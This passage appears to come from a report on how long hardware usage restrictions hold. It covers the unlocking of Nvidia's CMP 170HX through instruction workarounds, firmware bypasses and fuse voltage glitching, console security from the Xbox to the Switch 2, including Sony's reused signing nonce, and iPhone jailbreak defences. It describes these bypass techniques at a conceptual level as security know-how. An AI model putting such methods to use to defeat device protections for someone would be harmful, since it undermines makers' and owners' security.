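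### The CMP 170HX

The best-documented case is the CMP 170HX, a mining card that Nvidia launched in September 2021 at $4,299, according to TechPowerUp. It uses the same chip design as the A100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that Nvidia made the mining cards from chips that did not meet the A100's quality standards.

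Nvidia kept the memory bandwidth, about 1,500 gigabytes a second, because Ethereum mining depended on it. It cut back things that miners hardly needed:

- **Memory.** The card had 8 or 10 gigabytes, depending on the version. Ethereum's mining data took up about 4 gigabytes, according to Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*.
- **Processing units.** The card had 70 active units, compared with 108 on an A100.
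- **Connection to the computer.** It carried about 1 gigabyte a second.
- **Arithmetic.** Nvidia drastically slowed the fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step.

The slow instruction slowed AI software the most, because matrix multiplication consists of multiplications and additions. Xing calculates that the card's 70 units should perform 12.63 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS* measured 0.39 trillion with the slowed instruction, which is about 1/32 of that figure and less than a graphics card from 15 years earlier could perform.

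#### Avoiding the slow instruction

A program can get practically the same result by multiplying and then adding with separate instructions, which Nvidia had not slowed. Using two instructions instead of one halves the normal maximum speed, from 12.63 trillion operations per second to about 6.3 trillion, and niconiconi measured 6.25 trillion, 16 times the speed with the slowed instruction.

Xing tested this approach systematically and also found that it made 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times as fast. The gain for AI was smaller, with language models running over three times as fast at some levels of precision. One likely reason is that Nvidia had slowed 16-bit arithmetic much less, if at all. niconiconi measured 42 trillion operations a second, against a theoretical maximum of about 50 trillion.

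Nvidia had blocked one way of doing a calculation but left open another that was half as fast. This bypass used the slower way and did not alter the card, its firmware or the driver, so there was no signature check to defeat. The main work was rebuilding each program to avoid the blocked instruction, and a rebuilt program would then work on every CMP 170HX.

#### Restoring the memory

In the summer of 2026, owners found that they could also restore much of the missing memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had disabled it through firmware and that a software-only bypass raised the 8-gigabyte version to 64 gigabytes and the 10-gigabyte version to 40. This was a class break, because nobody had to open or solder the cards.

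A thread on Nvidia's own developer forum, *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, includes July 2026 tests of eight unlocked cards. The fused multiply-add ran at 12.6 trillion operations a second, almost exactly its theoretical speed, and the tensor cores reached 163 trillion on 16-bit numbers. 8-bit integer arithmetic was still limited to 44 trillion, although an A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The tester recommended formats that store a model in 4 bits but calculate in 16, which avoided the remaining limit much as earlier programs had avoided the multiply-add.

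Together, the eight cards had 512 gigabytes of memory. They ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and produced about 30 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. The slow connection between the cards still affected how well they could share the work. They performed well when each handled a different stage of the model and passed on only a small intermediate result, but they read prompts about four times more slowly when they split every stage between them, because they had to exchange much more data.

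These tests covered running models, not training them. Training usually requires cards to exchange large amounts of data after each step, so the narrow connection would probably slow it more. An AI restriction might therefore still be partly effective if a bypass restored the card's memory and arithmetic but not its connection.

Buyers valued the unlock enough to drive up used prices. Forum users recalled paying $150 to $200 beforehand and seeing $600 on the day the news broke. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reports a similar rise. However easy the bypass, the number of cards sold limits how many can be unlocked. Xing's rough estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue, is that the company sold 12,000 to 37,000 of these cards, depending on how sales divided between models.

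#### Getting past the fuses

The software bypass left some memory and many processing units disabled. Their settings were stored in the chip's fuses, tiny switches that a factory normally sets once to record which parts the chip may use. The disabled circuits were still on the chip, and on 10 November 2026 an engineer known as Kate published a way to activate them, according to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026).

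The attack was a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the chip's power supply timed to cause an error just when the chip should be enforcing a check. It got past the secure start-up and the lock on the fuses (Leong, *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, 2026). Kate could then set further fuses to enable the idle parts (Tom's Hardware, *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*). Kate told Nvidia about the flaw before publishing it (HardverFokusz.hu, *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját*, 2026).

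Nine of the ten cards Kate examined had 80 gigabytes of working memory, and the other had 64. The number of active processing units rose from 70 to between 120 and 126, more than on an ordinary A100, because Nvidia disables some units on that card too. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the attack also enabled NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between cards, and a faster connection to the computer. An owner could therefore remove the bottleneck that the software bypass had left.

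Leong reports early 16-bit results about 18% above those of an A100. This is plausible, because the extra units alone would give an advantage of 11% to 17%. But Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that only one benchmark supports the claim that the card beats an A100. Ten cards are also too few to show how many of the rest have working spare parts, especially since Nvidia built this model from substandard chips.

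Equipment for the attack cost about $8 to $10, but the attack had to be repeated on each card, and a mistake could destroy the card. Popular AI reports that other owners have reproduced the result. Most owners may still prefer the software bypass, which is reversible and gives them 64 of the 80 gigabytes.

The memory limit lasted nearly five years, probably because few people had reason to break it. Miners had no use for the extra memory, and after Ethereum mining ended the cards were cheap surplus. Tom's Hardware attributes the new interest in 2026 to a memory shortage and high prices for graphics cards. The years before that are weak evidence of how long the lock would have withstood a serious effort.

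### Limits held in the driver

When several cards train one model, they repeatedly exchange results. Direct card-to-card transfer lets one card read or write another's memory without copying the data through the computer's main memory. Nvidia withholds the feature from GeForce cards, although it would make a group of them more useful for AI.

In November 2026 an outside programmer released an open-source replacement for part of Nvidia's Linux driver, promising features that included card-to-card transfer on GeForce. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You* examined the code and found that the developers had verified it only on the V100, an older data-centre card, so the bypass was still unproven on GeForce. Some of the advertised speed came from running the V100's memory faster than its rating, which does not remove a usage restriction.

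Nvidia can disrupt a tool that works alongside its own driver by updating that driver, a risk that a replacement driver avoids. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest driver update breaks mVolt+ overclocking functionality* reports that this happened to a program that let owners of RTX 50 cards raise the power limit to 700 watts. Owners could keep the program working by staying on the older driver, as miners had done in 2021, but they would then miss later fixes and features.

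### Weaker cards for China

US export rules limit the AI performance of chips that companies may sell to China without a licence. One measure is total processing performance, which combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The ordinary RTX 4090 exceeded the limit, so Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 D to score lower. In *NVIDIA Readies GeForce RTX 4090 D for China*, btarunr compared the plan to Lite Hash Rate but noted that this time the reason was government policy, not market demand.

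Readers of the article disagreed about whether such a limit could hold. One argued that Nvidia could not meet the rules with a software limit, since the card would remain just as powerful and Nvidia had already released a driver that removed its mining limiter. Another thought Nvidia would choose something much harder to bypass because the US government, unlike disappointed gamers, could punish it for a failure. Nvidia released the card with fewer active cores than the ordinary RTX 4090. Reducing the active cores is a more durable limit than one in the driver, and it was a fairly easy choice because the rule capped overall performance rather than performance in one particular use.

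### A restriction by contract

Nvidia's licence for its GeForce drivers forbids owners from using them in data centres. A GeForce card is of little use for AI without a driver, so a company that follows the licence has to buy Nvidia's more expensive data-centre cards. The hardware does not enforce this rule. The same card and driver run just as fast in a data centre as in a home, so an owner can ignore the licence without having to bypass a technical restriction.

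The restriction works best against businesses that Nvidia can identify and sue. It also depends on Nvidia learning of violations, and Monfared and colleagues note that a chip's maker can no longer see how customers use it after the sale. In the discussion of the RTX 4090 D, one reader thought that AI companies would avoid altered drivers because they needed licensed software and official support. Another replied that Chinese buyers would not care about American legal terms, though both could be right about different customers.

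### Sorting the limits by location

The table groups the limits by where Nvidia placed them. The times run from the card's first sale to a public bypass, or to the earliest dated test of one.

| Limit | Location | What defeated it | Time | Work for each further card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-to-card transfer, GeForce | Driver | Replacement driver promised, unproven on GeForce | No time given | Little, if it works |
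| Half-speed tensor arithmetic, GeForce | Tensor cores, controlled by firmware | Firmware exploit | About 4 to 8 years | Little |
| Slow multiply-add, CMP 170HX | Firmware | Programs that avoided the instruction | Less than 4 years | None, after rebuilding the program |
| Memory up to 64 GB, CMP 170HX | Firmware | Software bypass | Nearly 5 years | Little |
| Remaining memory and processing units, CMP 170HX | Fuses | Voltage glitch | Just over 5 years | Physical work, with a risk of ruining the card |
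| Data-centre use, GeForce | Contract | Owners can ignore it | Not applicable | None |

Moving a limit deeper into the hardware made each unlock harder, because fuse settings required work on every card, while owners could easily copy the methods that removed firmware limits. Whether it also delayed the unlocks is less clear. The fuse settings on the CMP 170HX lasted only a few months longer than its firmware limits, and the GeForce tensor limit, which was in firmware, lasted longer than those fuse settings. Differences in demand may explain much of this, so these few cases cannot show how long a limit in each location would last against the same effort.

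Some cases do not fit this classification well. Owners got around the slow multiply-add without changing the firmware that enforced it, so it hardly mattered where the limit was located. The software bypass restored a card's other functions but left its restriction on 8-bit arithmetic in place. The fuse attack is an exception to the rule that nobody can restore circuits a factory has permanently disabled. Software alone could not re-enable the circuits, but they were intact, and the fuses that kept them idle could be changed.

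## How long did game consoles resist unlocking?

Game consoles are the best-documented test of usage restrictions. A maker sells millions of nearly identical machines for years, so the dates and methods of bypasses are easy to compare. By the end of 2010, customers had bought over 70 million Nintendo Wiis, 40 million Microsoft Xbox 360s and 35 million Sony PlayStation 3s, according to *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010), a talk announcement from the hacking group fail0verflow.

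Console makers also have a strong reason to defend their locks. They sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, as 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains. An owner who plays only copied games leaves the maker with a loss, whereas Nvidia made money on every card it sold to a miner.

Several kinds of people want to break the locks. Some owners want to play copied games or cheat online. Hobbyists want to run their own programs, known as homebrew, or install Linux, a free operating system.

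The contest began in the 1980s with the Nintendo Entertainment System, which contained a chip that blocked unlicensed cartridges. Prado's *Breaking the console* recounts that hobbyists physically disabled the chip and that some unlicensed game makers knocked it out with a voltage spike. The voltage glitch that unlocked Nvidia's CMP 170HX in 2026 was a far more precise version of the same idea.

### The original Xbox

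Microsoft launched the Xbox in America on 15 November 2001 (Copetti, *Xbox Architecture*). People who wanted to run Linux and homebrew broke its lock within four months, according to slides from a talk by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010).

To save money, Microsoft put the console's secret start-up code in a chip outside the main processor. The code and a decryption key crossed the circuit board unencrypted whenever the console started. Microsoft assumed the connection was too fast for amateurs to monitor, but they monitored it and published the code.

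Other people then found that the start-up code's check on the next piece of software did not work. Microsoft had planned to use a cipher in which any alteration would scramble everything after it, so the code only had to check the last few bytes. Late in the design, Microsoft switched to a cipher without this property, so attackers could change anything in the software except the last few bytes.

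Microsoft could not update the start-up code in consoles it had already sold. It gave new consoles a different key and a new check, but attackers could read the new key the same way, and the check missed certain changes when they were made in pairs.

XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* also criticises the decision to use one lock against Linux, homebrew and copied games. This gave three groups a reason to attack the same lock, and a hobbyist who broke it to run Linux also opened the console to copied games.

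### Xbox 360

The Xbox 360 went on sale in November 2005 with a much stronger design. Microsoft moved the start-up code into the main processor and added a hypervisor, a small program that ran beneath the operating system and let code run only after checking its signature. Fuses in the processor recorded updates so that owners could not go back to older, flawed versions of the system software.

The disc drive was the weak point because the processor could not verify discs itself and had to rely on the drive. During 2006 attackers altered the drive's firmware to accept copies. This let owners play copied games but not run their own programs. Hobbyists achieved that about 12 months after launch, according to the talk's slides, by exploiting a bug in the hypervisor.

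Microsoft fixed the hypervisor bug with an update, so attackers looked for ways to reinstall the flawed version. One method exploited a security check that took slightly longer when part of a guess was correct, which let attackers work out the right value piece by piece. Another was a reset glitch, a signal too short to restart the processor but long enough to make it accept altered code. Microsoft added random delays and repeated checks, but attackers found ways to return to software without them. The final version of the motherboard resisted every known physical attack, but it did not protect older consoles.

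Microsoft and attackers had a similar contest over the disc drives. In one version of the drive, Microsoft used a tiny wire inside the chip's package to prevent anyone from rewriting the firmware. Attackers cut the wire by drilling into the package, and companies sold kits to help inexperienced owners drill in the right place.

### Wii and PlayStation 3

Nintendo's Wii and Sony's PlayStation 3 both launched in November 2006. The Wii resisted unlocking for one month, according to the slides for Bushing, Sven and colleagues' talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), before add-on chips for its disc drive made it accept copied discs. Nintendo later released nine updates, eight of them mainly to close security holes, according to a transcript of the talk. About 30 million Wiis had a flaw in the code that runs early in start-up, which Nintendo fixed only in consoles it made later.

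The PlayStation 3 had no public bypass for more than three years. Sony let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS, although a hypervisor kept Linux away from some of the hardware, including the 3D graphics. Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, gives the sequence of events after Sony changed its mind:

- **September 2009:** Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS.
- **January 2010:** George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, gained control of the hypervisor.
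- **April 2010:** Sony removed OtherOS from older consoles through an update that owners needed for online features.
- **August 2010:** An Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that allowed copied games and homebrew.

Hotz's attack disturbed the PS3's memory electrically and was unreliable. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *ps3 exploit released* (2010) quoted another hacker who argued that the attack would never lead to a hacked PS3, because a separate protected area of the processor remained closed.

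PSJailbreak used a bug in how the operating system handled USB devices, and did not break into that area or the hypervisor either. The operating system could run copied games by itself, and the deeper protections did not prevent this. Sony fixed the bug with an update, but attackers found a way to reinstall older software.

#### The signing error

In December 2010, fail0verflow revealed a more serious mistake. Sony created each signature using a private key and a second secret number. That number should have been random and different for every signature, but Sony used the same one each time.

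Each signature gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the second number. Two signatures with different second numbers give two equations with three unknowns, which the attacker cannot solve. If both signatures use the same second number, there are only two unknowns, and the attacker can find the private key with simple algebra.

Anyone with the key could sign software that a console could not distinguish from Sony's own. The speakers had obtained the keys for several parts of the system, but not the one for games. A console could normally refuse unwanted software by checking a list of revoked files, but the speakers had found that an attacker could replace this list with an older one, so it offered little protection.

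### PlayStation 4

Sony launched the PlayStation 4 in November 2013 without OtherOS. The console had no hypervisor, and attackers could "just ignore" its security processor, according to *Console Hacking 2016* (marcan42, 2016). The group fail0verflow showed Linux running on it about two years later, at the end of 2015, in *Console Hacking 2015* (fail0verflow, 2015).

In 2017 the group published details of the exploit in *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit*. An attacker started in the web browser, then used a flaw in the kernel to take control of the operating system. Sony's later software did not have the flaws the group described, so owners could protect their consoles by installing an update.

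### Switch and Switch 2

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017. An exploit appeared 11 days later, according to Fragster's *Nintendo Switch 2 Vulnerability Uncovered One Day After Launch*, but it gave attackers only the limited access of an ordinary app. Hackers had Linux running on the console by February 2018. In April they published details of a hardware flaw in its main chip, Nvidia's Tegra X1, according to Warren's *Nintendo’s Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games*.

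The flaw was in the chip's boot ROM, so no update could repair it. GameInfinitus reports that researchers told Nvidia and Nintendo about it before it became public, and that widespread modification and piracy followed. Nintendo could protect only new consoles, by building them with a corrected chip.

The Switch 2 has so far done better. Nintendo released it in June 2025 and sold 17.37 million by the end of the year, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026). A developer found a minor exploit within a day of its release and used it to display a checkerboard pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*.

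In July 2026, Notebookcheck's *Switch 2* described an exploit that worked on every firmware version of both Switch consoles. But it was confined to an app's sandbox, the restricted area in which an app runs, and did not allow piracy or altered firmware. Developers quoted in *Nintendo Switch 2 Hack Still Years Away* (Sabi, 2026) thought a full bypass could take years.

### Xbox One

The Xbox One, launched in November 2013, is the best example of a console that was not unlocked quickly. Microsoft engineer Tony Chen joined the Xbox security effort in 2011 and helped design the console with the chip maker AMD, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. He explained the design publicly in 2019.

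According to 3mdeb's notes on the talk, Chen treated the owner as the attacker. An owner can connect equipment to any part of the circuit board, so the console could not trust data from its disc drive, hard drive or working memory. It could trust only the inside of the main chip, whose features were too small for most attackers to alter at a reasonable cost. Chen accepted that someone with a semiconductor laboratory might still succeed. Microsoft aimed to make a modification cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600.

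The $600 has to be the cost of modifying each console, so Microsoft had to prevent class breaks, in which one attack works on every console, or at least be able to repair them. Even a $600 modification might appeal to someone who wanted to copy 30 games that would cost $1,800 to buy.

The console had several layers of protection:

- A security processor inside the main chip handled the secret keys, and the rest of the chip could not read them.
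- Each key was available only during the stage of start-up that needed it.
- A hypervisor kept games, apps and system software in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Each had its own key for encrypting memory.
- Fuses prevented the console from returning to revoked start-up software.
- The main system files were read-only, so a restart returned the console to an approved state.

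The keys also changed between software versions. A flaw in one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a conference talk. Microsoft could replace all the critical code except the security processor's boot ROM.

Chen claimed in the abstract of *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that neither the Xbox One nor the PlayStation 4 had been cracked for piracy or cheating in almost six years. The claim about the PlayStation 4 is hard to reconcile with fail0verflow's work running Linux on the console, unless that does not count as cracking it for those purposes.

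Attackers did find smaller flaws in the Xbox One. An exploit published in November 2019 gave users of the console's developer mode extra privileges, but Microsoft patched it ten days later, according to ConsoleMods' *Xbox One:Scene History*.

#### The 2024 exploit

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit for the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. It took control of the virtual machine that runs apps. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the developers said this was not a jailbreak, because developer mode already gave owners access to the same environment.

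Microsoft patched the flaw and removed from its store the app that the exploit relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). But other hackers had combined the exploit with a weakness in a game to copy decrypted games off the console. When an update appeared to block their method, they found another that worked on two of the newer software versions.

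Brandt later wrote in a forum thread, crtasm's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that neither developer had expected decrypted games to be accessible in this way. He still did not consider the exploit a proper hack of the console, because it had not reached the software that controls the virtual machines. The exploit did not let owners run copied games on an Xbox One.

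#### The 2026 boot ROM break

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated Bliss, an attack on the boot ROM of the original 2013 model. TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

The boot ROM contained only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, and a commenter on crtasm's thread reports that this code had no known bugs. Gaasedelen instead used two voltage glitches to make the processor malfunction. The first stopped it from turning on its memory protection, and the second made it run code Gaasedelen had supplied.

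Microsoft had expected such attacks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the boot ROM inserted random delays, which made glitches hard to time. Microsoft had also disabled the signals that engineers normally use to follow a chip's progress. Gaasedelen had to infer what the chip was doing from indirect signs, such as its power consumption, and needed millions of trial runs to find suitable timings.

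Even then, each glitch worked only about once in 100 attempts, so both would work on the same attempt only about once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If each attempt took one second, the console would take nearly three hours to start on average. The attack is also a per-device break because every console needs extra hardware. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* judges it impractical for widespread use.

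On a console where it works, though, the bypass takes effect before the security processor checks any signatures, so the attacker can decrypt all the firmware and control everything that runs afterwards. What an attacker learns from one console might also help them find software flaws in others. Microsoft cannot repair the weakness in the 2013 model because it is in the silicon (Schneier, 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*).

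The attack has not been shown to work on later models. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists protection against physical glitches as a feature of the Xbox One X, a later model.

Bliss came more than 12 years after the console's launch, when the lock had already served most of its commercial purpose. Microsoft announced in July 2020 that it had stopped making two of the later models, and the console's successors went on sale that November.

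### Years to the first public bypass

In the table, a console counts as bypassed once the public could obtain a method, or a detailed account of one, that let the owner of an ordinary console either run copied games or control the operating system with unapproved code. Exploits confined to an app do not count, and neither does officially permitted use of Linux or developer mode. The time is measured from the console's first launch in any country.

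| Console | Launch | First public bypass | Years | Weakness | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | About March 2002 | 0.3 | Exposed start-up code and a faulty check | No |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 | 1.0 or less | Disc drive firmware; later a hypervisor bug | Hypervisor bug: yes. Drives: only partly |
| Wii | November 2006 | About December 2006 | 0.1 | Disc drive that add-on chips could control | Nintendo's updates failed to |
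| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | 3.8 | Operating system bug | Yes, but attackers could reinstall older software |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | Between late 2015 and 2017 | About 2 to 4 | Operating system bug, reached through the browser | Yes |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | Boot ROM open to voltage glitches | No, on the 2013 model |
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | Boot ROM flaw | No |
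| Switch 2 | June 2025 | None by July 2026 | More than 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The seven consoles with a known bypass resisted unlocking for a median of 1.1 years. The uncertainty over the PlayStation 4 does not affect this figure, because even the console's shortest possible time is above the median.

Leaving out the Switch 2 biases the median downwards, because the calculation includes only consoles whose locks have failed. If the Switch 2's lock lasts a long time, the median of all eight consoles will be between about 1.6 and 2.5 years, depending on the date used for the PlayStation 4. The table also omits the PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series consoles, so it covers well-known cases and is not a complete survey.

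The definition matters more for individual consoles. If app-level exploits counted as bypasses, the Switch would have lasted 11 days and the Switch 2 one day. If copying decrypted games counted, the Xbox One would have lasted 10.6 years, until July 2024, but the median would not change.

### Does allowing hobby software delay attacks?

The PlayStation 3 resisted unlocking much longer than other consoles of its generation. Michael Steil, a guest speaker in fail0verflow's talk, explained this by arguing that hackers mainly want to run Linux or homebrew, so they have little reason to break a console's lock if its maker allows this. He argued that they will eventually break the lock if the maker doesn't, and that piracy will follow as a side effect.

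Steil therefore counted the PlayStation 3's time from September 2009, when Sony released the model without Linux. This gives about 12 months, similar to the Xbox 360's time. A member of fail0verflow made the same argument in a Slashdot comment (2010), writing that nobody with the necessary skill had cared about attacking the console while it ran Linux.

The signing error gives this explanation some support. Once attackers could decrypt Sony's files, they needed only simple algebra to recover a private key. The lock was evidently weaker than it seemed in its first three years, so much of the delay was probably due to attackers' lack of effort.

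Several readers of Steil's article disagreed. Some thought most console hackers wanted piracy from the start and mentioned homebrew mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. One pointed out that the first Xbox 360 bypass, altered disc drive firmware, only allowed copied games. Steil had left it out of the table of hacks and their motives. Another doubted that PSJailbreak could have been developed in the four months after Sony removed Linux from older consoles. Its makers may have started when the slim model appeared, or for unrelated reasons. Steil agreed that piracy seemed to have been a key motive for PSJailbreak.

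The PlayStation 2 is also an awkward case, because Sony sold a Linux kit for it and the slides still list piracy as the reason hackers broke its lock. But the kit cost extra and arrived well after the console, so it may have done little to satisfy hobbyists.

Steil made the argument partly to explain the PlayStation 3, so later consoles are a fairer test of it. The Xbox One has an official developer mode, which owners activate by registering as app developers and entering a code from the console on Microsoft's website, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. They can then run homebrew, including programs that imitate older consoles, without breaking the lock. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* notes that, for this reason, parts of the community saw hacking the console as unnecessary.

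The PlayStation 4 and the Switch had no comparable mode, and both were unlocked much sooner. This fits Steil's argument, but three consoles are a small sample. Even if hobby access made no difference, the Xbox One would have had a one in three chance of lasting longest.

The PlayStation 4 had no hypervisor and the Switch had a serious flaw in its boot ROM, but the Xbox One had neither weakness. Most Xbox One games were also available on PC, which gave people who wanted to copy or modify them an easier target.

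Developer mode probably reduced the number of skilled people attacking the Xbox One, but it cannot explain why those who did attack it found it so hard. Gaasedelen still needed two precisely timed glitches and millions of trial runs to defeat the oldest model. The case that hobby access delayed unlocking is stronger for the PlayStation 3, because its lock failed within a year of Sony deciding to stop offering Linux on new consoles.

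## Why did phone jailbreaks become rare?

Jailbreaking an iPhone means removing its restriction to approved software, and in the early years it was free and easy. Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007, and before the end of the year owners could jailbreak one by visiting a website called JailbreakMe. Many owners had good reason to jailbreak their phones, because the first models worked only with selected mobile networks and lacked many features, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*. In February 2013 people downloaded a jailbreak called evasi0n more than seven million times in four days.

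For several years, a public jailbreak followed most major versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, within months. The table compares three of those versions with iOS 26. (Apple skipped the numbers 19 to 25.) A Chinese group called Pangu Team released the iOS 9 jailbreak, and Fortune (2015) reported it the same day.

| Version | Apple's release | Public jailbreak | Days | Newest iPhones covered? |
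|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 6 | 19 September 2012 | 4 February 2013 | 138 | Yes |
| iOS 7 | 18 September 2013 | 22 December 2013 | 95 | Yes |
| iOS 9 | 16 September 2015 | 14 October 2015 | 28 | Yes |
| iOS 26 | 15 September 2025 | 7 August 2026 | 326 | No, only models from 2019 and 2020 |

The early intervals got shorter, and the iPhone became harder to jailbreak only later. Vice reported that a jailbreak from the iOS 13 period was the first since iOS 10 to work on every device on the day of its release. iDownloadBlog's opinion piece *With iOS 26 over the horizon* declared iPhone jailbreaking a thing of the past and reported that iOS 17 still had no public jailbreak when iOS 18 came out in 2024.

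### The position in late 2026

That verdict was slightly premature, because in August 2026 the developer Lars Fröder, known as opa334, released Dopamine 3.0. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) describes it as the first jailbreak for iOS 26. It works only on the first two releases of iOS 26 and only on devices with Apple's A12 or A13 chips, which date from 2018 and 2019.

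Owners of newer phones got less from jailbreaking. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) lists the iPhone 12 to 15 as jailbreakable up to iOS 17.3.1, which Apple replaced in March 2024. Someone with an iPhone 15 would have had to skip every update for more than two years to use a jailbreak. The guide lists no public jailbreak for the iPhone 16 or 17.

In October 2026, the security company Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1 at the Hexacon conference in Paris, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). Calif also jailbroke Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo, on the day it went on sale. In November it showed a jailbreak that worked in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables features attackers often exploit. That jailbreak also appeared to survive an update to iOS 27.2, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update*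 (2026).

Calif found the flaws with help from AI and does not plan to release a tool. MacTechNews reports that iOS 27.2 fixed most of the flaws used in the October demonstration. The newest iPhones' protections have failed in a demonstration, but owners still have no jailbreak they can use.

### How Apple strengthened the lock

After checking signatures at start-up, iOS also checks the signature of each program it runs. The conference talk *State of iOS Jailbreaking in 2025* (opa334, 2025) calls this check, known as code signing, the main thing a jailbreak has to bypass. To pass, a program must come with the operating system, from the App Store, or through a registered developer's account. The kernel enforces the check, so jailbreakers traditionally took control of the kernel and switched the check off.

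Restarting the phone undoes most recent jailbreaks, because the start-up sequence loads a clean copy of the system. Dopamine users have to reopen its app after each restart, and users of another tool, palera1n, have to connect the phone to a computer. An untethered jailbreak takes effect again automatically after a restart, which generally requires exploiting an additional flaw. Calif's untethered jailbreak was the first since iOS 9, according to WinFuture.

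Jailbreaks are also short-lived, because Apple soon stops approving the older versions of iOS that they work on. Apple fixed four of the six flaws behind evasi0n within six weeks of its release, and anyone who installed the update lost the jailbreak.

The method fails if an old flaw returns. Siguza (2025), a security researcher, recounts that a flaw called SockPuppet, which Apple had fixed in iOS 12.3, reappeared in iOS 12.4. Siguza suspects that Apple developed 12.4 from a separate copy of the code and forgot to include the fix. A jailbreak developer then began testing new versions for other old flaws and soon found one that worked.

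#### Protecting the system from its own kernel

In 2013 Apple added the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the keys to the owner's data. An attacker who controls the kernel does not automatically control the Secure Enclave. This separation does more to protect data than to prevent jailbreaking, but it can make a jailbroken phone less useful. On the iPhone 8 and X, for example, users of the palera1n jailbreak have to turn off the passcode and face or fingerprint recognition.

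Other changes limited what an attacker could do with the kernel. During start-up, recent iPhones load the kernel's code into a reserved area of memory and then lock the hardware so that nothing can alter the code. Jailbreakers could no longer rewrite the code that checked signatures, so they had to change the data it relied on instead. Apple describes a similar arrangement for the firmware of the phone's smaller processors.

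Apple then protected some of that data too. Page tables record which parts of memory a program may use and whether it may run code from them. On newer iPhones, a small component called the Secure Page Table Monitor controls these tables, and Apple designed it to protect them even if an attacker has taken over the kernel. As of August 2026, there was no public bypass for it on iOS 17.4 or later, according to opa334's release notes for *Dopamine 3.0*. This is why the jailbreak stops at iOS 17.3.1 on many phones.

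#### Checking pointers and memory

Many exploits begin with a memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The attacker often uses the error to change a pointer, a stored memory address that determines where the program goes next. Since the A12 chip of 2018, iPhones have protected important pointers with a short code calculated from the address and a secret key. If an attacker changes the address but cannot calculate the matching code, the phone's check of the pointer fails.

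Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025, tries to stop the attacker earlier, at the memory error itself. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the right tag to use the block. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how this catches two common errors:

- **Running past the end of a block.** Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that spills into the next block fails.
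- **Using a block after giving it up.** The system changes the tag when it reuses the memory, so the old tag no longer works.

The chip checks the tag on each access, and a mismatch crashes the program. The tags are four bits long, which allows 16 values, so a blind guess would succeed about once in 16 attempts. An attack that needed two independent guesses would succeed about once in 256 attempts, and each failure would leave a record.

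Apple's researchers spent five years attacking the system during its development. They tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware companies had used against real phones, but could not get any of them to work. These results are limited evidence because Apple was testing its own product, and outsiders soon made progress. In May 2026, Calif published the first public exploit to corrupt kernel memory despite the new protection, on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Its iPhone 18 Pro demonstration came five months later.

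### Two flaws that Apple could not repair

A boot ROM exploit can bypass many of these defences, because the boot ROM runs before the operating system. In September 2019 a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Newer iPhones, with A12 and A13 chips, were not vulnerable to it, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019).

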